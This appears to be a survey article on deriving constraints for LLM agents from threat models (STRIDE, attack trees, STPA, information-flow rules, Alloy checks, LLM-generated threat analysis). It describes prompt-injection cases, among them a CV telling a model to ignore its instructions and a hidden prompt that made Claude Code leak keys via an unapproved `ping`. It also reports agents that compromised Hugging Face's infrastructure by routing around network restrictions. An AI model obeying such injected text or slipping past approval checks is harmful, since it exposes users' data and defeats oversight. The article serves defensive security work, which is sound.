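# Automated translation of threat models into constraints on language-model behaviour

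## Threat models, requirements and the places where a constraint can act

A threat model is a structured statement of what a system must protect, who may attack it, what those attackers can do, and which parts of the system its defenders trust. Security engineers use threat models to decide which protections ordinary software needs. Language models now need the same analysis, because developers connect them to email accounts, file systems and payment services, where a misled model can do real damage. Translating a threat model into rules that a language model must obey takes several steps, which researchers have begun to automate. Most of their systems start partway through, from a policy or design document that already states what the rules should achieve.

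### What a threat model contains

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for language models that act through software tools. The assets to protect are the users' data and the integrity of what the system does on their behalf. Attackers target these assets by trying to leak private data, get production files deleted under the guise of debugging, redirect a payment, or plant something in the system's memory that will corrupt later sessions. They can write prompts, put text into web pages, emails and documents that the system will read, and watch its behaviour to refine the next attempt. They usually cannot read other users' private data or the exact internal security policies.

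A trust boundary is a line where material from a less trusted party enters a more trusted part of the system. Siu and colleagues draw it between authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user, and everything else, such as a web page. They assume that the system takes one step at a time and waits for the result, and that ordinary login and access control exist. They leave denial of service out of scope, so a defence that fully addresses this threat model may still fail under a flood of requests.

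Analysts can start with any of these parts. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, starts with selected data and models how it could be attacked and defended.

Plenty of working threat models are much looser. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, describe a threat model as a list of identified threats with a mitigation strategy for each. Such a list can be long and sensible and still leave open whether a particular event counts as a breach. Bau and Mitchell (2011), in *Security Modeling and Analysis*, ask for three definitions: how the system behaves, what resources and access the attackers have, and which properties must survive. The last has to be sharp enough that, for every possible behaviour, one can tell whether the property holds or fails. (Bau and Mitchell keep the words "threat model"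 for the attackers' resources alone, which is narrower than the sense above.)

A standard example of a formal attacker is the Dolev-Yao model from the study of network protocols. This attacker can read any message on the network, split it into parts and store them, remove messages, and send new or copied ones to anybody. In the usual idealised version, it cannot decrypt anything without the key. Each ability is a rule that a program can execute, so a model checker, a tool that enumerates a system's possible executions, can try the combinations. A model checker cannot use an informal statement of the same worry, such as "someone might intercept our traffic", because it contains no such rules.

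Three methods for producing threat models come up repeatedly in work on language models. One is STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, a page on Adam Shostack's website. Analysts often apply it to a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them.

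An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it below. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) gives the example of opening a safe. An attacker can either pick the lock or cut the door open (an OR node), but overhearing the combination requires both listening in and getting the owner to say it (an AND node). If each leaf is assigned a cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. Which branches matter depends on the attacker, since organised criminals might resort to bribery but bored graduate students rarely do.

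System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, and its standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The analyst names the losses to prevent and then the hazards, which the Finnish research centre VTT defines as system states that precede a loss. The analyst then maps which component commands which, and asks when it would be unsafe for a controller to give each command, not give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) supplies sentence templates for the answers, such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E", which looks much like a rule for a software agent.

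### Agents, tool calls and the shared channel

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as hybrid systems that combine traditional software components with AI models. A language model only produces text. The developer gives it descriptions of some functions, and the model requests one by naming it in its output with arguments, such as `send_email` with a recipient and a body. This request is a tool call. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The paper separates retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something in the world.

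Siu and colleagues write one step of this loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, \mathbf{M}_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and $\mathbf{M}_t$ is the agent's stored memory. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its action, so the same input can lead to different actions on different occasions.

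Everything to the right of the bar reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. That sequence contains both the developer's rules and the text of any web page the agent has just opened. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control commands on the same channel as voices, so callers could whistle commands into the phone. A signalling standard of the 1980s prevented this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

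Databases got a comparable repair for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance and passing the visitor's text separately, as a value that the engine can never interpret as an instruction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no counterpart to this repair, because a model only ever predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

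This is prompt injection, which uses text meant to redirect the model. The text can come from the user (direct injection) or from outside content the model reads, as in the CV (indirect injection). Siu and colleagues object to definitions of indirect injection that require only "outside text containing an instruction", because an instruction on a recipe page to bake at 350°F would qualify, and an agent told to follow the recipe should obey it. They count an action as the result of indirect injection only if an unauthenticated source prompted it and it does not serve the user's task.

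This makes constraints harder to write. A ban on all outside instructions would stop the recipe along with the attack. This is over-blocking, the refusal of actions that a legitimate task needs. According to figures that Siu and colleagues cite, one detector of injected text lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under attack.

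### From threat to constraint

According to the industry group SAFECode (2017), the way to find suitable defences is to identify likely threats and the consequences of a successful attack. It helps to distinguish two intermediate statements between the threat and the working defence. A web shop's search box can illustrate the whole chain.

| Link | What it is | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A way for an attacker to reach a goal | A visitor types database commands into the search box, and the database runs them and returns the customer table |
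| Security requirement | What the system must or must not do so that the threat fails | Text from the search box must never change which command the database runs |
| Specification | The requirement in terms that one can check against the system's recorded actions | Every query in the database log matches an approved template, apart from the values filled in |
| Constraint | The rule in its working form | The shop's code can reach the database only through parameterised queries |

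For an agent, the constraint is a rule on the model's behaviour, and the difficult step is usually turning a requirement into a specification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from academic and industry security researchers, points to requirements such as "do not share sensitive data", where what counts as sensitive depends on context and cannot be expressed in formal policy languages. The paper proposes that a translation is correct if the natural-language source and the formal policy agree on what to authorise in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the natural-language source is ambiguous. The sources are user prompts, system prompts and regulations, so the criterion covers only the later part of the chain from threat to constraint. A policy could match its source text and still fail to stop the threat because the source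 text was wrong.

In the framework of Siu and colleagues, the formal definition of a secure action fails to enforce one of the stated security requirements. In their example, a user tells a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page includes the words "use payment method ending in 9876". Siu and colleagues class this as a security violation even though a purchase with that card serves the task, because only the user should choose how to pay. Their formal definition, however, requires task AND action AND (source OR action) AND isolation. Here "task" means that the agent is still pursuing an authorised objective, "action" that this particular step serves it, "source" that the instructions came from authenticated parties, and "isolation" that data flows only where permissions allow. Since "action" is already required separately, the condition (source OR action) excludes nothing,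 and the definition allows the purchase unless the isolation condition rules it out. A reader can find this gap only because Siu and colleagues wrote the definition as a formula rather than in prose.

### The prompt, the judge and the check

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, and one requirement is that customer records must not leave the company. A constraint that serves this requirement can act in three places.

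The developer can write a prompt-level constraint into the instructions of the model that does the work. This takes almost no work to add and can express anything a sentence can. Its weakness is that the model itself must follow the rule, and an attacker's email arrives in the same stream of text as the rule.

Policy-level constraints act from outside that model. One kind uses a second model, called a judge, to check whether inputs, outputs or proposed actions break the policy. A judge can consider meaning, for example whether the body of an email is in effect a customer record, even if it isn't labelled as one. But it is still a language model reading text that an attacker may have shaped. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares it with a reference monitor, the component in classical security that permits or rejects each action according to a policy, and finds it unpredictable in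 that role because no precise specification determines its decisions.

The other kind is a deterministic check, program code that allows or blocks a tool call by fixed rules without using a model. For the email assistant, the code might refuse every `send_email` call with a recipient outside the company's domain. The wording of an email cannot change the result of this check. However, the code cannot distinguish customer records from harmless content, and it also blocks legitimate replies to customers. David C nonetheless recommends that designers concentrate on deterministic safeguards, and passes on a rule from an exchange between two developers: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level.

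A deterministic check also protects only the routes that it covers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its list of commands let `ping` run without approval. A prompt hidden in a code file could instruct the agent to read secret keys and then `ping` an address containing them, and the resulting address lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. Preventing such gaps requires complete mediation, the security principle that every request must pass through the monitor. This is hard to achieve for an agent with a general-purpose shell.

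### What it means for a constraint to hold

Bau and Mitchell call a system secure if no trace, meaning no sequence of actions that could arise from intended use or from an attacker, makes a desired property fail. Applied to constraints, this becomes

$$\forall A \in \mathcal{A}\;\; \forall \tau \in \mathrm{Runs}(S, A):\;\; \tau \models \varphi$$

Here $S$ is the system with the constraint in place, $\mathcal{A}$ is the class of attackers the threat model allows (including one who does nothing, so that ordinary use counts), $\mathrm{Runs}(S, A)$ is the set of runs possible with attacker $A$, and $\varphi$ is the requirement in checkable form. The formula means that, for every attacker in the class, every run of the system satisfies the requirement.

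This is a demanding statement, because one bad run refutes it even after a thousand clean ones. A language model samples its actions, so even a very unlikely violation is possible, and a constraint that depends on a model's judgement will hardly ever meet the definition. A weaker version bounds the probability of a violation for every attacker in the class. Experiments usually measure less than that, namely the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (Maloyan, 2026) shows that for discrete outputs, such as a judge's verdicts, this rate estimates vulnerability relative to a fixed family of attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, can use attacks outside that family.

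The security formula of Siu and colleagues is weaker in a different way, because it covers one action in one context and does not range over attackers. They acknowledge that requiring it at every step of every run would still allow some leaks. For example, an agent could copy a sensitive file into a repository and later open the whole repository to all users of the machine. Each step can serve the task, but together they expose the file.

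The claim is also relative to $\mathcal{A}$. A constraint that holds against a class of attackers also holds against any smaller class within it, but it may not hold against a larger one. Suppose the email assistant can send data out only by email. The check on recipients works against attackers who can only write to the company from outside, since none of the assistant's messages can reach them. But if an attacker has taken over an employee's mailbox, an injected instruction to forward the customer list to that employee passes the same check, and the attacker gets the records.

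The choice of property matters as much. In the Needham-Schroeder protocol, two parties exchange secret numbers over a network. Years after it was published, Gavin Lowe found that someone in the middle could learn the secrets and pose as one of the two parties. Bau and Mitchell point out that this attack broke a property many users would have expected, though not one the designers had claimed.

Trust assumptions can also narrow the claim. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off. No outside attacker directed them. Their direct network connections were restricted, but they could still use a shared package service that would make requests on their behalf. A threat model that trusts the agent's own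 model excludes such runs by assumption, so a constraint could satisfy that threat model even while they happened. The paper instead treats the model as untrusted. Under that assumption, a prompt-level constraint may still reduce how often the model attempts something forbidden, but it cannot support a guarantee.

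## Deriving security requirements from threats

Analysts commonly derive security requirements from threats in three ways. Some look the threat up in a catalogue that pairs it with a standard control. Others write down the attacker's goal and negate it. Users of STPA work back from losses.

Whatever the method, somebody has to decide which threats deserve a requirement. Shostack (2014), in *Requirements Cookbook*, argues that important threats violate important requirements, so finding threats forces designers to decide which ones matter. Myagmar, Lee and Yurcik (2005) allow four responses to a threat: accept the risk, transfer it (e.g. through insurance), remove the feature that causes it, or reduce it with a countermeasure. Only a countermeasure can become a constraint on a model. Removing the feature might mean taking the email tool away from an agent, which is crude but leaves no constraint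 to enforce.

### Catalogue lookup

For a lookup, the analyst needs a data-flow diagram and a list of known threats. For each element in the diagram, she identifies the threats that apply and notes the control that goes with each. *Threat Modeling*, an article for Microsoft developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, applies STRIDE this way to a sample system, going from its data flows, data stores and processes to mitigations. The lookup works because each STRIDE category is the failure of one security property, and engineers already know the usual controls for each property.

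| STRIDE threat | Property that fails | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Logins, signed messages |
| Tampering | Integrity | Write permissions, checksums |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Audit logs, digital signatures |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Read permissions, encryption |
| Denial of service | Availability | Rate limits, quotas |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Permission checks, minimal privileges |

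For applications built on language models, Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan to use newer lists alongside STRIDE, including the Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. When they wrote, ATLAS contained 58 attack techniques, six of them specific to language models. An analyst following their method would match the application's diagram against these lists, then take the mitigations that ATLAS suggests. MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, serves the same purpose for agents and sorts threats by the layer of the system they affect.

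Lookup is quick and needs little security expertise. But it produces a control, often without a written requirement for the control to meet. In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Mead makes this complaint about ordinary software projects, where "requirements" tend to be lists of features such as passwords, firewalls and virus scanners. She regards these as mechanisms for satisfying unstated requirements, such as authenticated access. The equivalent for an agent would be "add a prompt-injection filter", but nobody can tell whether the filter is good enough without knowing the requirement behind it.

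Generic controls can also miss threats specific to a system. Suppose a STRIDE review of an office calendar identifies information disclosure as a threat, for which the standard control is read permissions. An agent that manages the calendar passes every permission check, because its job is to read events and send emails about them. It can still put the contents of a private event into an email to a colleague. In *Threat Modeling*, an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) report that STRIDE has a moderately low rate of false positives and a moderately high rate of false negatives.

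A smaller problem is that threat catalogues change between editions. In the OWASP edition that Jedrzejewski and colleagues used, entry LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure. In the 2025 edition, LLM06 is excessive agency, meaning an agent with more power than its task needs. A constraint that records only "mitigates LLM06" therefore no longer shows which threat justifies it.

### Negating the attacker's goal

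van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, starts from what the system should achieve. His input is a model of the system's goals, its components and users, and the objects they handle. The analyst takes a template for a security goal and applies it to each sensitive object. The confidentiality template is

$$\neg\,\mathrm{Authorized}(ag,\, ob.\mathrm{Info}) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\mathrm{KnowsV}_{ag}(ob.\mathrm{Info})$$

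In words, an agent $ag$ (a person or a program) without authorisation for the information in object $ob$ never knows the object's value. In this notation, an agent knows a value when it has the correct value in its memory.

Negating a security goal gives an anti-goal, which is what an attacker would want. The analyst then asks who would benefit from the anti-goal and why, which often reveals a larger aim that the attacker could also reach in other ways. Next she asks how the attacker could achieve the anti-goal and breaks it into smaller ones, much as in an attack tree. A branch ends when it reaches either something the attacker can do unaided (an anti-requirement) or a condition in the software that the attacker can exploit (a vulnerability). Finally, she chooses countermeasures for these endpoints, and each countermeasure becomes a new security goal.

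Van Lamsweerde's main example is online banking. The goal is that nobody except an account's owner, proxy or manager knows both the account number and its PIN. The anti-goal is that a thief knows both. The analyst breaks down the anti-goal by looking for facts about the domain that would make it true. Here, somebody knows both if they know an account number and find the matching PIN, or know a PIN and find a matching account number.

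The thief can therefore fix an account number and try PINs, which banks usually prevent by limiting the number of attempts, for example to three. But he can also fix a PIN and try it on one account after another, so that no account gets enough wrong guesses to trigger the limit. Van Lamsweerde notes that this second method matches a sophisticated real attack reported by other researchers. The analysis yields two requirements, one against repeated PIN checks for an account and one against repeated account checks for a PIN.

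He also lists operators for generating countermeasures. A designer can forbid the vulnerability, hide it from the attacker, assign the threatened goal to a less vulnerable component, weaken the goal so that the threat no longer affects it, or tolerate the attack and limit its effects. The designer chooses based on how severe and likely the threat is and how well each option fits the system's other goals. For an agent, reassigning the goal could mean moving a rule from the prompt into program code.

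The result depends on which facts the analyst thinks to include and which goals she negates. If she had written down only that account numbers lead to PINs, the second attack would not have appeared. In another of van Lamsweerde's cases, an online shop with a separate payment company, the useful anti-goal was "the item is sent but not paid". This negates a business goal, so an analyst who negated only templates such as confidentiality and integrity would have missed it.

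At the time of writing, van Lamsweerde had tried the method on only four cases, although the goal-modelling approach behind it had been used in more than 25 industrial projects. He leaves open when the cycle of requirement, anti-requirement and countermeasure ends, since each new goal can be attacked in turn. An anti-goal also needs an attacker who wants it, so anti-goals do not cover honest mistakes. An older technique, which van Lamsweerde builds on, covers mistakes by looking for obstacles, which are any possible conditions that would make a goal fail, whether or not somebody intends them.

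### Working back from losses

STPA can begin without assuming an attacker. The analyst first checks each command for the four kinds of unsafe control action. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining step, in which she writes loss scenarios, the causes that could lead to each unsafe command or otherwise to a hazard. Every item links back to a hazard and a loss, so anyone who later wants to delete a rule from an agent's policy can look up which loss it was there to prevent.

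This takes a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 5 components and 20 commands could require documenting 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Their arithmetic is 20 × 4 × 4, so the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of commands, although they describe the potential growth as exponential. At that rate, an agent with just three tools could still require 12 unsafe control actions and 48 scenarios. They have a language model draft these for an engineer to review.

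The advantage over the attacker-centred methods is that one of the four questions covers what happens if a command is *not* given. Few threat catalogues would contain an entry for an agent that moves a meeting and fails to tell anyone. But the four questions don't require the analyst to consider what an intelligent opponent knows or would try next. She is supposed to assume a worst-case environment, but she has to think of including an attacker in it herself. The analysis also produces no requirements for channels missing from the diagram.

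### The calendar agent

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to agents with one narrow job. They exclude general-purpose agents because precise safety requirements are hard to state for so wide a scope. Their example agent resolves scheduling conflicts after each change to a user's calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends an email to an address.

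Even this agent can do harm without an attacker. In their example, a user books a noon appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and includes details of the appointment.

The derivation starts with the stakeholders, both direct (the user) and indirect (the other people at the events). For each stakeholder, the analyst lists what they value, turns each value into a loss, and asks which behaviours of the agent could cause it. Somebody then decides which losses are serious enough to address. This is looser than full STPA, because Doshi and colleagues go straight from losses to behaviours without considering the four kinds of unsafe command. The input is a set of stakeholders and tools, and it doesn't include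 a threat model in the usual sense, which would describe an attacker and their abilities. The example contains two chains from stakeholder values to agent behaviours.

| | Privacy | Timely communication |
|---|---|---|
| Who values it | The user | The other attendees |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | REQ1: notification emails contain only the event's essential details, and nothing private (such as a personal reason for the change) unless the user authorises it | REQ2: when the agent changes an event, it promptly tells all the other attendees |
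| Specification | SPEC1: an event's details are private to people not attending it, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no `send_email` call may contain data private to its recipient | SPEC2: directly after each `update_event`, the agent makes one `send_email` call to every attendee |

SPEC1 is an information-flow rule, which restricts where data may go depending on where it came from. Let $a_t$ be the agent's action at step $t$, let $\mathrm{src}(m)$ be the calendar data from which a message $m$ derives, and let $\mathrm{readers}(d)$ be the attendees of the event that a piece of data $d$ belongs to, plus anyone the user has cleared. One can then write SPEC1 as

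$$a_t = \mathrm{email}(r, m) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall d \in \mathrm{src}(m):\; r \in \mathrm{readers}(d)$$

REQ1 requires someone to judge what is private. SPEC1 replaces that judgement with a check of the attendee list. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so its title may not appear in an email to him, and nobody has to recognise that the title is sensitive. But the replacement isn't exact, because SPEC1 allows a personal remark that the user typed into the description of the meeting with Bob to be sent to everyone at that meeting.

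SPEC1 can also be too strict. The agent chose 3 pm because of the appointment, so on a literal reading the new time derives from private data, and the agent is not allowed to tell Bob when the meeting is. Doshi and colleagues point out that tool results go into the model's context, where they can influence everything the model does afterwards. If every event in the context counts as a source, hardly any email is allowed once the agent has called `list_events`. A workable version needs something like the systems they cite, which pass on labels more selectively, or SPEC1's option for users to confirm labels themselves.

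SPEC2 is an ordering rule. With $\mathrm{Att}(e)$ for the attendees of event $e$ and $n$ for their number, and leaving out what the emails contain, it becomes

$$a_t = \mathrm{update}(e) \;\Rightarrow\; \{a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+n}\} = \{\mathrm{email}(x) : x \in \mathrm{Att}(e)\}$$

A program can check this rule against the record of tool calls, but the rule again differs from the requirement. "Promptly" has become "directly after", and an email can satisfy the rule without mentioning the change. The two specifications can also conflict, because SPEC2 requires an email that SPEC1 may forbid.

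### Four tiers of enforcement

Doshi and colleagues sort the agent's possible data flows and tool-call sequences into four tiers. The blocklist covers what the system always refuses, such as putting private data into `send_email`. The mustlist covers what has to happen, such as the emails after an update. The allowlist covers what may proceed without the user's approval, such as the first email to each attendee after a change. The confirmation tier covers doubtful or high-stakes cases that the user must approve, such as an email that includes private information. Doshi and colleagues want a component separate from the agent to intercept each tool call and apply the tiers, so that the agent cannot bypass them.

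The developer decides how strict to be, and the paper's options have quite different drawbacks. The most conservative option is to block `send_email` whenever the agent has called `list_events`. That stops the leak, but the agent presumably has to list events to find a conflict, so the policy would also block the notifications that SPEC2 requires. A more flexible policy removes unrelated events from the model's context before it writes the email. Developers who accept some risk could allow emails that follow an approved template or pass a keyword filter. They could also ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company. Used alone, that last option would miss the leak in the example, since the emails went to colleagues.

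### Labels on tools and data

A program can enforce an information-flow rule only if it can tell which data are private. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for declaring and calling them. MCP has only a few optional annotations and advises clients to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues want to require each server that offers tools to label them, stating at least what each tool can do (read, write or execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its outputs are verified or untrusted.

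Each label is a key-value pair, so a rule can refer to it directly. The system would block data labelled `confidentiality: private` from reaching a tool labelled `capabilities: external_write`. The server can also mark an item as "unsure" under the key for personally identifying information, in which case the system asks the user.

However, one tag per item is too coarse for SPEC1. The title of the meeting with Bob can be sent to Bob but not to anyone who isn't attending, so neither "public" nor "private" is correct. The label has to list the permitted readers. A developer could add a key for this list, since the scheme allows arbitrary keys, and Doshi and colleagues plan to extend the labels to identity, scope and provenance.

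The labels also have to be accurate. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on tools it builds itself, but on an open market, a tool's author could label a harmful tool harmless. They suggest limiting agents to trusted vendors or certifying labels before use, and hope it may eventually be possible to verify some labels against the tool's code. Until then, the company is trusting whoever wrote the label, and it should record that in its threat model.

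### What the Alloy check proves

To test the design, Doshi and colleagues modelled it in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their model contains execution steps, tools and messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They define hazards as conditions that are true or false in a given state. For example, `private_leak` is true if private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Safeguards are steps that must occur at certain points, such as the user confirming before data goes to an untrusted destination.

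The Alloy Analyzer then searches every possible run up to a fixed size for one in which a hazard occurs. Without the policies, it quickly found such runs, including some that leaked private data into an external email. With the policies, it found none. Because a policy that blocks everything would also prevent leaks, it was important to check that useful runs remained possible. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

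The search is exhaustive only within its bound, so it would miss a leak that needs more steps or events than the bound allows, although people who use Alloy generally expect most design errors to appear in small cases. The result also applies only to the model, which assumes that every label is correct, that every tool does only what it declares, and that nothing reaches a tool without passing the policy. Doshi and colleagues did not test a real agent, and they leave building the component that would intercept tool calls to future work. The check therefore supports the claim that the rules, if enforced, would rule out the hazards they wrote down. It does not cover hazards they left out.

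### When a set of constraints is enough

Suppose the analyst has a list of attack paths, each a sequence of steps that ends in a loss. A constraint stops a path if it forbids at least one of the steps. A set of constraints $C$ then suffices for the list $P$ if

$$\forall p \in P\;\; \exists c \in C:\;\; p \cap F_c \neq \emptyset$$

where $p$ is the set of steps in a path and $F_c$ is the set of steps that constraint $c$ forbids. In words, every listed path contains a step that some constraint forbids. This is a covering problem, since the constraints together have to cover all the paths, and a designer can look for the cheapest set that does so.

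Three ways the medical appointment could leak illustrate this. The first, an honest mistake in an email, is the case Doshi and colleagues describe. In the second, an attacker hides an instruction in the text of a calendar invitation. In the third, an illustration that is not from their paper, the agent copies private text into a shared event. The table compares three rules: SPEC1 as they wrote it, a ban on emails to addresses outside the company, and an extra rule that `update_event` may write text into an event only if all its attendees may read that text.

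| What the agent does after reading the private event | SPEC1 on `send_email` | Company addresses only | Extra rule on `update_event` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: emails Bob that the meeting is moving because of the appointment | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Injected request: emails the appointment's details to an outsider | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Shared event: writes the reason into the description of the meeting, which Bob can open | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

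SPEC1 covers both email paths, so the ban on outside addresses adds nothing for this list. But SPEC1 does not cover the path through the shared event. The copied text inherits its private label under SPEC1, but SPEC1 restricts only `send_email`, and the agent never emails the text. SPEC2 makes this path slightly riskier because it has the agent email Bob about the change, which gives him a reason to open the event. SPEC1 and the rule on `update_event` together cover all three paths.

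Another problem arises if the sentence about the appointment loses its label when it is stored. When the agent next calls `list_events`, the sentence comes back as part of the meeting's description. A system that assigns labels by event would then treat it as readable by everyone at the meeting, and SPEC1 would let the agent email it to them.

Van Lamsweerde asks what would be sufficient for somebody unauthorised to know the information. That question is more useful here than asking which tool caused the incident, because an analyst who starts from the tool will tend to write a rule about email. Bob can learn about the appointment from anything he can read, including a shared event. The bank's limit on PIN attempts has the same defect as SPEC1, since it blocks one way of reaching the attacker's goal and leaves the other open.

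A designer can also look for a step that all the paths share. In all three, the model sees the appointment's title, though it only needs to know that the user is busy from noon to one. If `list_events` returned the times of unrelated events without their titles, one rule would cover the whole list. The example conversation opens with a notice that includes the new event's title, so the designer would have to remove it there too.

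Even this covers only the paths on the list. Suppose `update_event` can change who is attending, and an injected instruction tells the agent to add an outsider to the medical appointment. The model doesn't need to know the appointment's title to do this. The agent copies no text into another event, so the change is allowed under the extra rule on `update_event`. Once the outsider counts as an attendee, he is an authorised reader under SPEC1, and the agent may email him the details. The designer could close this path by requiring the user's confirmation for any change to an attendee list.

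## Using language models to produce the threat analysis

Constraints can only cover attack paths that somebody has listed, and listing them by hand is slow work for security experts, so developers have started using language models to do it. These tools read a description of a system and return threats, usually with suggested mitigations. A mistake in the threats can carry over into every constraint derived from them.

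### From a description to a list of threats

*STRIDE GPT*, an open-source tool, accepts several kinds of input. In the simplest case, the user enters the type of application, how people log in, and whether the application is exposed to the internet or handles sensitive data. The user can also point the tool at a code repository or draw an architecture diagram, from which a parser extracts the components, connections and trust boundaries.

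The command-line version produces the threat model from a written description in a single pass. For a codebase, a planning model divides the code into subsystems, an agent explores each one with file-reading tools, and a final pass looks for threats that span several subsystems. The agents can load reference cards, such as OWASP's list of risks for agents or MITRE's catalogues of attack techniques. The MITRE cards include an instruction to use only catalogued technique numbers, because models otherwise tend to invent them.

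The tool lists threats by STRIDE category with possible mitigations. It can also generate attack trees, risk scores and test cases in Gherkin, a plain-language format for describing a starting situation, an event and the expected result. Of these outputs, the test cases are the closest to a specification, since a tester can run them and see whether they pass.

If the user describes an agent, the model looks for patterns such as persistent memory and adds the matching threats, such as memory poisoning. It also writes attack chains. In one, a poisoned document changes an agent's goal, and the agent then misuses a tool and leaks data. But the model can only find patterns that the user describes, so if the user forgets to mention persistent memory, the analysis may omit memory poisoning.

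ThreMoLIA, a system proposed by Jedrzejewski and colleagues, would use more material: requirements, design documents, diagrams, earlier threat models and, after release, monitoring data. A retrieval component finds the documents most similar to the user's request and adds them to the prompt, together with the data-flow diagram and instructions on how to reason. Software then checks the format of the result and tests its content, and users see a "health score". Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that important details may get lost if the retrieved text is too long. They also cite evidence that language models favour text written by other language models. Since the database would include earlier threat models, a mistake in a generated threat model could be retrieved and repeated in a later one.

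ThreMoLIA was still a plan when the paper describing it came out in 2025. The only trial used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo on one simple application, without the retrieval component. The model's reply let the user choose whether to analyse the whole system or a single component, and which threat framework to follow. The paper reports no accuracy figures and notes that the field has no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model.

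### What the accuracy figures measure

A threat analysis can list threats that aren't real or miss real ones. An expert can check for false threats by reading the list, but checking for missing ones requires a separate reference list, which most evaluations don't have.

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested a narrower skill by giving eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) descriptions of six threats to 5G networks and asking which STRIDE categories applied to each. Four of the models had extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity text. The ground-truth labels came from an earlier published study.

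The main score was the F1-score, which penalises both wrong and missing labels, reduced in proportion to the share of unusable answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} \times (1 - \text{share of invalid outputs})$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct labels, $FP$ the number of wrong ones and $FN$ the number of missing ones. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next token, the best score was 68.75%, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with worked examples in the prompt. It found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco had adapted to cybersecurity from the same model family, scored 62.86% at best.

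These scores are worse than they look, because 14 of the 36 possible labels are correct and ticking every category for every threat would therefore score 56%. Only three of the 26 greedy-decoding configurations beat that. However, the test covers only six threats, and results from models of this size are weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026. Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that their results show fundamental limitations of current language models, but their evidence is too limited to support that. The test also doesn't measure whether a model would miss a threat, because it supplied every threat to the models.

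For STPA, Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft braking system. They gave the model the losses, the hazards and an image of the control structure, all from the *STPA Handbook*. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. The paper cites two earlier evaluations in which about half of the outputs or fewer were correct.

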